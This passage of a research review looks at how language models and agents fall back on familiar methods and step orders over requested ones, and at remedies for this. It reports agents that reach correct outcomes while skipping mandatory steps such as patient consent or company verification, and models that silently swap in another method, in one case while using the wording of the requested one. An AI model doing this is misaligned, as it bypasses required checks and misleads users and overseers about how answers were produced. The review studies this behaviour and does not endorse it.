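Jang and colleagues wrote 164 questions of this kind. Eighty are variations on ten logic puzzles, and the other 84 are adapted from AIME and the hardest level of MATH500, another collection of mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini proposed five changes to each original mathematics problem. OpenAI's o4-mini and a human checker then removed any that were contradictory, unsolvable or too close to the original, which left 84 of the 1,100 proposals.

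One proposal starts from an AIME problem about two sprinters, Zou and Chou, who run six races. Zou wins the first. After that, whoever won the last race has a 2/3 chance of winning the next. How likely is Zou to win exactly five of the six? There are two ways this can happen:

- Zou loses one of races 2 to 5. The loss has a probability of 1/3, the win straight after it also 1/3, and the other three wins 2/3 each. The loss can fall in any of four races, so the total is 4 × (1/3)² × (2/3)³ = 32/243.
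- Zou loses race 6, which has a probability of (2/3)⁴ × 1/3 = 16/243.

The probabilities add up to 48/243, or 16/81. In the changed version, Zou and Chou run only one race, which Zou wins, and the question is how likely Zou is to win exactly one race out of one. The answer is 1. But the problem still includes the sentence about the chances of winning the next race, and a model that follows habit will start multiplying thirds.

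Each model answered every question 16 times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are separately trained reasoning versions of the models named beside them, and the other four models can run with or without reasoning.

| Model | AIME, without | AIME, with | MATH500, without | MATH500, with | Puzzles, without | Puzzles, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
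| Qwen3-32B | 43 | 30 | 47 | 31 | 68 | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | 43 | 21 | 54 | 23 | 65 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 46 | 40 | 47 | 38 | 54 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52 | 46 | 50 | 48 | 66 | 66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 47 | 36 | 32 | 73 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 46 | 42 | 41 | 35 | 30 | 38 |

Reasoning lowered the score in 17 of the 18 comparisons, though by only 0.3 points for Gemini on the puzzles. Many of the gaps are smaller than the published margins of error, but those for the two Qwen3 models are far larger. On the original versions of the same problems, Qwen3-32B with reasoning scored 73% on AIME and 86% on MATH500.

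The mathematics scores should be read with some caution because two of the six mathematics samples printed in the appendix have wrong answers in the key. One key gives x = −1 as a solution to an equation, though that value would mean dividing by zero. The other gives 1/36 as the minimum of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84. A model that solved either problem correctly would get no credit, so careful reasoning might even lower its score. The puzzles are better evidence because their answers are obvious. For example, the question in one is which of 12 identical coins is heavier.

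The models usually noticed the changed condition. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each answer took the condition into account. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning, 96% of the puzzle answers passed this check, but only 38% of those were correct. Without reasoning, 74% of the answers that passed were correct.

Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which the familiar solution takes over:

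- **Interpretation overload:** the model tries out several readings of a plain condition instead of accepting the obvious one. The rabbits that became only temporarily infertile seem to belong here.
- **Input distrust:** the model treats a condition as a typo or a translation mistake. One prompt stated that the question was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a well-known puzzle about moving disks between pegs). A model took this for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.
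- **Partial attention to instructions:** the model uses only some of the conditions, usually the later or more prominent ones.

They also used embeddings to compare each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and changed problems. When reasoning models reached a wrong answer, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning went on. Accuracy dropped little until that share passed about 40%, so a model can evidently start on the old solution and still recover.

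### Told to use an unsuitable kind of reasoning

The changed problems don't specify a method, but the prompts in *Compliance versus Sensibility* (Tan, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) do. Each problem in that study calls for one of three kinds of reasoning: deduction, which applies a general rule to reach a certain conclusion; induction, which works out a rule from examples; or abduction, which looks for the most likely explanation. The researchers told eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, to use each kind in turn, whether or not it suited the problem. A language model then classified the reasoning in each answer, and its labels matched human labels 89% of the time.

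In 43.5% of answers, the model used the kind of reasoning that suited the problem instead of the kind it was told to use. In 18.6%, it followed the instruction and used an unsuitable kind. In most of the rest, the requested kind was also the suitable one. So when the two differed and the model used one of them, it used the suitable kind about 70% of the time.

Tan and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of the open models. The probes could nearly always identify the kind of reasoning the prompt had asked for, even when the answer used another. As with the rabbits, the models seem to have encoded the request without following it.

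It's harder to say whether habit was the reason. Most written solutions to deductive problems use deduction, so the suitable method is also the familiar one. A model would behave the same way here whether it picked the method that works best or copied the one most common in its training data.

Larger models didn't reliably follow the request more often. Llama-3.1-8B used the requested kind of reasoning in 65% of its answers, more than Llama-3.3-70B did. Olmo 3 7B had the lowest rate, at 39%. Turning on reasoning mode made the Qwen models choose the suitable method more often and the requested one less often.

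### Where reasoning helps and where it hurts

On Ordered CommonGen, reasoning seemed to have the opposite effect, since o1-mini kept to the requested order about twice as often as GPT-4o-mini. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu et al., 2025) offers a partial explanation. It found that 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval when told to reason step by step before answering. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed (90.6% to 90.2%).

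Li and colleagues then read the answers to see what had gone wrong. Reasoning often helped with exact wording, such as using the letter q six times, and with formats such as valid JSON. It hurt when a model planned the content and lost track of a simple limit, such as a maximum word count, or when it added something meant to be useful, such as English text in an answer that was supposed to be entirely in another language. Putting four words in a given order requires exact wording, so the gain on Ordered CommonGen fits this pattern.

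Whether the instruction applies to the answer or to the reasoning may also matter. A requested word order applies to the final sentence, which a reasoning model can check before answering. In the rabbit puzzle, the model switches to the familiar method while reasoning, before it has an answer to check. McCoy and colleagues' results for o1 make this explanation plausible, because they suggest that common text can have an advantage in the intermediate steps too.

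Models also have trouble following instructions about their reasoning. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions, each with a rule such as reasoning only in French or without commas. On average, the models followed the rule in 15.6% of cases, compared with 57.3% when the same rules applied to the visible answer instead. No model ever reasoned entirely in capital letters or in JSON, and compliance was generally lower on harder sets of questions.

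These rules concern the form of the reasoning, so breaking them doesn't mean that a model used a familiar method. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the cause is training, which rewards correct final answers and puts little weight on the form of the reasoning. Some newer models follow such rules much more often. In *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), GLM-5.2 followed eight kinds of instruction about its reasoning between 23% and 81% of the time, depending on the kind, while the older Qwen3-32B never exceeded 23% on any of them.

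### Agents that keep to the usual order of steps

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent of Ordered CommonGen for agents. They used SWE-agent, a program that lets a model fix bugs in real software. Its standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch.

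Liu and colleagues had four models work on 497 bugs under several plans. With no plan, Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral, still mostly went through the four phases in the standard order, so this is its default. When told to patch the code before writing the test that reproduces the bug, it generally still wrote the test first.

They scored order by noting when each phase first happened and finding the largest set of phases that were in the requested order:

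order score = phases in the largest correctly ordered set ÷ phases in the plan

The requested order was find, patch, reproduce, validate. An agent that reproduces the bug before patching it reaches these phases at positions 1, 3, 2 and 4. At most three of the four positions are in increasing order (such as 1, 3 and 4), so the agent scores 0.75. Devstral-small averaged 0.75 on the bugs it fixed and 0.71 on the others, although it covered 99% and 93% of the phases, respectively. When asked for the standard order, with a reminder every five steps, it scored 0.99 and 0.97.

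The other three models had order scores between 0.35 and 0.73, but these are hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues count a new test as reproducing the bug only if it comes before the first patch, and as validation if it comes later. If they kept this rule for the reordered plan, an agent that followed the plan perfectly would appear to have skipped a phase and would score 0.75. Devstral-small is the clear case of a model falling back on the usual order, because it covered nearly every phase and so must have written a test before patching. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from finding the code to patching it, as the new plan required, but it had also done this without a plan.

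Agents seem to skip steps much more often than they rearrange them. *MANTRA* (2026) tested agents against procedure manuals and found that missing steps made up 76% of the failures, while steps in the wrong order made up only 2%. A typical mistake was to change a record without first looking it up. But looking up a record before changing it is already the sensible order, so these figures don't show how agents behave when a manual requires an unusual one.

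In practice, agents sometimes do steps in the wrong order. *PRISM* (2026) lists this among the four main kinds of failure in 35 business agents, and gives the example of an agent that asked for a customer's reason for cancelling before checking their eligibility. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a standard agent handling telephone-company support cases solved the problem and passed every procedural check, including order, in 17.5% of 160 runs. That figure doesn't show how many of the other runs failed because of order alone.

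### Right answers by the wrong route

A reader can find a misplaced word by comparing the sentence with the request, but may see no sign that a model has replaced the whole method, because the answer reads well and is often correct. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success", where the agent reaches the right end state but violates mandatory constraints on the way.

In recent tests, models often replaced the requested method with a familiar one. *CXBench* (2026) covers 840 runs by customer-service agents. In 55.5% of them, the agent reached the right outcome by the wrong process, and in only 13.8% were both right, so agents broke a rule in about four in five of the runs with the right outcome. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that act on behalf of patients. In 254 of the 921 runs that achieved everything required, the agent broke a procedural rule. Claude Opus 5 completed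 the most cases but broke a rule in 36% of them. The most common problem was missing permission, usually the patient's consent.

Violation rates depend heavily on how strict the rules are. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 of the 58 runs where it got a perfect score for the outcome. But one very common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which often makes no difference to the result.

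Skipping a check is more serious when the check is the purpose of the task. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, gave four models written procedures from 13 areas of business. In one area, verifying the identity of companies, each model reached between 31% and 49% of its correct answers without using any of the required verification tools. This area was an extreme case, and correct answers that bypassed the procedure made up only 2% to 4.5% of runs overall. Still, a bank that looked only at the answers could not have told which companies the model had checked.

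Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal the substitution either. Tan and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to use abduction to decide whether Montana is home to the city of Missoula. The model used the language of abduction, writing that it would look for the "most probable and simplest hypothesis", but it then used deduction, citing a premise that directly stated the answer.

### Whether the cause is the same

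The link between these failures and word order is an inference, since nobody has shown that they have a common cause. The resemblance is strongest for Devstral-small, which has a measurable default order of steps and mostly kept to it when the plan specified a different one. The rabbit and Tower of Hanoi examples also fit, because the wrong solution in each case was a famous one.

Other findings fit the familiarity explanation less well. Reasoning improved word order for o1-mini but made most models worse at the changed problems. An agent that skips a consent form may be taking the shortest route to its goal rather than following a habit. None of these studies compared the probabilities of the familiar and requested methods, or tested the same models on word order. If familiarity is the cause, changed versions of the most widely copied problems should be the hardest. Researchers could check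 this for models with public training text.

### The case for overriding an odd instruction

Ignoring a strange instruction can be sensible. People misremember puzzles and paste in the wrong template, and a model that solves the intended problem without comment is then more useful than one that takes every word literally. Some results support this. On one set of logic problems, Olmo 3.1 32B got 69% right when it used deduction against the instruction and 39% when it followed the instruction and used another method, though the difference was much smaller on some other sets. Liu and colleagues likewise think that agents override an order when another one works better, and they argue against training agents for strict compliance. Devstral-small fixed somewhat fewer bugs under the reordered plan.

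But error correction doesn't explain all of the failures. A requirement to get a patient's consent, for example, couldn't be mistaken for a typo. Jang and colleagues also added hints to Qwen3-32B's prompts, including that the problem had no typos and that the model should follow the instructions as written. Depending on the hint, its score on the changed AIME problems rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%. If the model had only been correcting suspected mistakes, telling it there were no typos should have raised its score more, even allowing for errors in the answer key.

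In practice, users can't rely on a model that silently replaces the method they requested. Someone who asks for an unusual method may have a reason that isn't in the prompt, such as a legal requirement or a need to check a result a second way. The model can't always infer that reason, but it can follow the instruction and note possible problems, or state that it used a different method. The user who asked about infertile rabbits could then see that the answer was about fertile ones.

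## What reduces the bias

Remedies for order problems have three different goals. For the 24 orders of dock, dog, jump and water, a perfect result for each goal would be:

| Goal | Perfect result for the 24 orders |
|---|---|
| Obey a requested order | 24 sentences, each with the words in the order of its own request |
| Ignore an irrelevant order | Equally good answers to all 24 prompts when none of them asks for an order |
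| Vary the outputs | Many different sentences, with the words in any order |

A model can reach one of these goals and completely fail another. None of the studies below tested a remedy on more than one goal, so a remedy's success on one is no evidence that it works on another.

Default-order bias is a failure to follow instructions about order. Of the remedies described earlier, reasoning before answering helped o1-mini a lot, while giving an example sentence made most models do worse. Changing a model's hidden states weakened its preferences between word pairs, but nobody used this method to produce a requested order.

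### Checking the order and trying again

A program can check word order with very little compute, as in Ordered CommonGen, and query the model again if the order is wrong. The retry needs sampling or a different prompt, because greedy decoding from the same prompt would return the same wrong sentence.

How much retries help depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a formula for the share of prompts that succeed at least once in k tries:

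success within k tries = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

Here pᵢ is the chance of success on prompt i in a single try. If every prompt succeeds 55% of the time, the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds is 1 − 0.45³, or 91%. If instead half the prompts always succeed and the other half succeed 10% of the time, the single-try average is still 55%, but the three-try average is only 64%, because 73% of the hard prompts fail all three times.

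| Tries | Every prompt at 55% | Half at 100%, half at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 91% | 64% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 83% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 98% |

A correct answer takes 1.8 tries on average in the first case and 5.5 in the second. The difference is even larger with very hard prompts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance of failing every try shrinks exponentially for each problem as the number of tries grows, but the average over all problems can shrink much more slowly if enough of them have success rates near zero.

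Default-order bias is probably uneven, because some defaults are much stronger than others. If the default is 2 nats ahead of the requested order, the model produces the requested order 12% of the time, or about once in eight tries. If the default is 6 nats ahead, the model produces the requested order about once in 400 tries.

Success rates also vary from task to task. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. The Claude Opus model passed six tasks every time and eight tasks never, so even a perfect checker choosing among its attempts could have found correct answers for only 17. The Grok model passed just one task every time, but it passed 20 at least once. Retries would help the less consistent model more. These were agent tasks, not requests for a particular order. Ordered CommonGen has no comparable figure because Sakai and colleagues took only one answer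 per prompt in each run.

A program that checks only order will also accept bad sentences, such as "My favorite words are water, dock, jump, and dog." A person or another model must judge quality, and every retry requires the model to generate another full answer.

### Forcing the order during decoding

Constrained decoding prevents wrong orders as the model generates its output. Before the model picks each token, a program sets the probability of every token that would break a rule to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. This is called masking.

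The rule can be written as a finite automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads the text. For the order water, dock, jump, dog, the machine starts in state 0, moves to state 1 when *water* appears, to state 2 when *dock* follows, and so on. The text may end only when the machine is in state 4. The rule can also accept different forms of a word, such as *jumped*, and block a word until the words before it have appeared.

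Masking can guarantee the order of a sentence but not its quality. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a masking tool had to end a sentence with "in the park" and produced text ending "an heavily secured.in the park". The mask blocked only the tokens that would have made the required ending impossible, so the rest of the sentence didn't lead up to it.

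A model can also keep delaying the required word. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) found that GPT2-Large with masking satisfied only 20.5% of the tested rules, mainly because the model got stuck repeating itself. Some other systems satisfied close to 100%, but their output was significantly less fluent.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates a further problem with masking, using strings of five binary digits. A string that starts with 0 may continue only with 0, so 17 strings are valid: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If the model gives all strings equal probability, each valid one should have a probability of 1/17. But masking leaves the first digit equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 every later digit must be 0, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2.

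Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the general formula:

probability with masking = original probability ÷ (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

Here α is the total probability of the valid tokens at each step. For 00000, α is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so masking raises the sentence's probability from 1/32 to 1/2. A small α raises a sentence's probability, so masking favors the sentences in which it forces the model most often. A sentence that starts badly and needs forcing to the end can become much too likely.

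Reddy and colleagues cite research in which strict output formats lowered performance by 10% to 30%. In one of their own examples, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and give only the answer in a fixed format. When masking enforced the format from the start, the model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it first wrote a free draft and then put the answer into the required format, it correctly answered 14. Over six models and four sets of problems, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%, but it required a second pass. These tests were about format, and drafting might not help with word order. The draft would probably use the default order, which could make the requested order even less likely.

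Zhang and colleagues' own system, Ctrl-G, looks ahead instead:

P(next token | rule) ∝ P(next token) × P(the finished text satisfies the rule | text so far and next token)

As in Bayes' rule, Ctrl-G multiplies two factors, the large model's probability for the next token and the probability that the finished sentence will then meet the constraint. If *water* has to come first among the required words, "Into" can become more likely as the opening word because it makes a sentence with that order more likely. Calculating the second factor exactly would mean adding up every possible continuation, so Ctrl-G estimates it with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler language model trained to imitate the large one.

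Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate story continuations from 1 to 5. Some continuations had to include one to three given phrases. They compared GPT-4 with Ctrl-G running on a model with 7 billion parameters:

| System | Quality without a rule | Quality with required phrases | All phrases included | All phrases included and quality above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.48 | 4.44 | 56% | 56% |
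| Ctrl-G | 4.13 | 3.98 | 100% | 89% |

The rule lowered Ctrl-G's quality by only 0.15 points. But the comparison puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues generated 128 answers per prompt and kept the most probable one, when a program could have searched for one that contained all the phrases.

The phrases could appear in any order. Zhang and colleagues enforced an order only in a separate test, where a small model filled gaps in stories. The given fragments had to stay in their original order, which was also the order in which they made sense.

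*ABS* (2025) combined an automaton with beam search, which extends several partial sentences at once and keeps the best ones. On its own version of Ordered CommonGen, it kept the requested order every time, compared with 99.8% for OpenAI's o1 and a much lower rate for GPT-4o. But the orders came from reference sentences, so each one already suited a natural sentence. ABS would still guarantee an unusual order, but the test doesn't measure how well such a sentence would read.

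An older experiment suggests what could go wrong. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) scrambled sentences and used beam search to find the most probable order of the words. Beam search tended to use the easy words early and then had to fit in the rest, as in a sentence that ended "housed in the fine 1967, period inside". Cutting up the whole sentence and rearranging the pieces worked better, but this method also looks for the most probable order, so it would need changes to keep a requested one.

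Constrained decoding also needs access to the model's probabilities at every step, which ordinary chatbot users don't have. Ctrl-G's extra time per token grows with the size of the automaton, but not with the length of the text.

### Adding random words to the prompt

Random text in a prompt can make a model's answers more varied. In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) put a random word or sentence before questions such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". They asked four models 100 questions, 100 times each. With a random word, Gemma 3 4B's median number of different answers per question rose from 18 to 35, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 16 to 18. Adding more random words, up to ten, made no significant difference.

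Even Gemma's improvement is smaller than it looks. Its entropy, which also reflects how often each answer appears, rose from 3.85 to 4.16. If these figures are in bits, the only common unit that fits the counts, this is like going from 14 equally likely answers to 18. Most of the additional answers must have been rare. (An appendix reports similar gains from meaningless strings of letters, but its figures are identical to those for random words, which suggests a copying error.)

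Agrawal and Goyal aimed for variety in the answers and didn't measure their order. They called half of their questions "ordered", meaning only that the question mentioned a ranking, as in "most watched Olympic sports". One such question was to name the ten largest African countries by area. Only one set of answers is correct, so more variety would mean more mistakes.

Using a random word takes almost no extra computation, but the word carries no information about which order the user wants. Asking for several answers with their probabilities, as in verbalized sampling, doesn't provide that information either.

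### Training a model to keep a requested order

Some of the most direct evidence that training can help models follow a requested order comes from *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)* (Lu, Brahman and colleagues, 2023). The researchers left GPT-3 unchanged and trained a small second model, an adapter, to correct it. At each step, a program multiplies GPT-3's probability for every token by the adapter's and rescales the results.

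Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an adapter for GPT-3 that makes it use CommonGen keywords in the order given in the prompt. The reward was the order score multiplied by a fluency score, so a sentence with the correct order but bad English earned little. To save money, they used a smaller imitation of GPT-3 during training. They also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-3 on human-written sentences that had the keywords in the right order.

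| Model | Correct order (%) | Fluency score | Overall human rating (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 37.0 | 94.9 | 2.60 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 72.9 | 74.0 | 2.50 |
| GPT-3 with adapter | 88.5 | 92.6 | 2.88 |
| GPT-4 | 84.8 | 95.5 | 2.96 |

Fine-tuning doubled the share of correct orders but made the sentences much less fluent. The adapter did better on both measures. Fine-tuning cost $156.82, while the GPT-3 outputs needed for the adapter cost $28.59, not counting the computing power to train it.

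This test was probably easier than the one by Sakai and colleagues, who used all 24 orders of each set. GPT-4 scored 84.8% on this test, whereas the newer GPT-4o scored only 53.3% on theirs. The experiment still shows that training can make a model much better at keeping a requested order with little loss of fluency. A similar adapter might improve a current model less, because there are fewer errors left to correct.

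Training can also prepare a model for masking. *GrammarRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to adapt models to the grammar the mask would enforce. This improved greedy decoding under the mask by an average of 9.8 points on three tasks. The reward combined two measures: how likely the output was given the input, and how well the input could be reconstructed from the output. Either measure alone encouraged a different kind of bad output. The tasks required a particular structure, so it is unknown whether this works for word order.

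### Training a model to ignore an irrelevant order

Logic puzzles need the opposite kind of training. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) describes making a copy of each training problem with its independent premises shuffled and its answer unchanged. Three models were trained on about 1,000 original problems from each of three logic tests, with and without the copies. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on test problems with their premises in the original order and shuffled.

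| Model | Training | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | originals only | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | with shuffled copies | 70.7 | 69.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | originals only | 54.9 | 52.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | with shuffled copies | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | originals only | 44.2 | 44.5 |
| Mistral-7B | with shuffled copies | 58.7 | 58.4 |

Training on the copies made the models more accurate but didn't clearly make them less sensitive to order. Accuracy rose by about the same amount on both kinds of problems, and the gap between them shrank substantially only for Llama-2-13B. He and colleagues didn't report flip rates, which would measure sensitivity more directly. Mistral-7B's large gain should also be read with some caution, because training on the originals alone had made it slightly worse.

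The shuffled copies doubled the amount of data, but they still helped when He and colleagues compared models after the same number of training steps.

A second experiment shuffled the steps of worked solutions, keeping each step after every step it depends on. If step 3 uses the results of steps 1 and 2, for example, the valid orders are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions and identified the dependencies. Adding reordered solutions raised average accuracy by another 1.4 to 4.6 points over training on the solutions in one order. Shuffling the steps without regard to their dependencies was usually worse. On one test with shuffled premises, it lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 77% to 69%.

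More shuffling wasn't always better. On one test in the original order, accuracy rose from 77% with one shuffled copy per problem to 83% with three, then fell to 78% with five. Shuffling premises and steps together was worse than shuffling only the steps in 15 of 18 comparisons.

A more direct method is to penalize a model for changing its answer when the options are reordered. In *Zuse*, Imam (2026) trained a family of decision models this way. The model receives a question and a copy with the options shuffled, and a permutation-consistency loss penalizes differences between the probabilities it gives each option in the two versions. For example, if "Anna" gets 90% in one order and 60% in the other, training pushes the two figures closer together.

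With the 27-billion-parameter model, switching the order changed the answer in an average of 4.5% of cases across eight training runs with this loss, compared with 6.4% across twelve runs without it. The two groups of runs also used different data, so the loss may not explain the whole difference. Adding reordered copies lowered the rate only from 13.6% to 13.1%, and that step also changed the training in another way.

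This fits the results of He and colleagues. Shuffled copies give a model more examples of right answers, which can improve accuracy, but only the loss directly rewards giving the same answer twice.

Training a model to be more consistent can make it less accurate. A stronger version of the loss reduced flips in the 4-billion-parameter model from 10.5% to 6.8% but lowered its accuracy by about 1.5 points. A weaker version did not visibly reduce the largest model's accuracy. Another option is to ask every question in two orders and average the probabilities. This reduced the smallest model's flips from 6.9% to 5.2% but requires running the model twice per question. Imam, who founded the company that sells Zuse, doesn't disclose Zuse's training data or the exact settings of the loss, so other researchers can't repeat the training.

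Nobody tested whether any of these models became worse at following a requested order, which is the main risk of this kind of training.

### Training a model to vary its answers as people do

Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers about as varied as those of a group of people. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. If people give each of two answers half the time, this chance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and the other 10%, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Dividing the model's chance by the human one gives 1.64, where 1 would mean equal variety.

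Four models were fine-tuned on real answers to three large social surveys. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every combination of model and survey. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B was the closest to human variety before training, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it fell again.

Fine-tuning on human solutions to programming problems also brought the models closer to human variety, including two models whose programs had been too varied. Skobelev and colleagues proved that the gap in variety can't be larger than the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from human ones. So a model that matches people's answers closely enough must also match their variety.

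A model can vary its choices as much as people do without sharing their preferences. If 90% of people choose A and the model chooses B 90% of the time, the ratio of its variety to theirs is a perfect 1. The same would apply to word order. Measuring variety and preferences also wouldn't show whether the model puts *water* first when a user asks it to.
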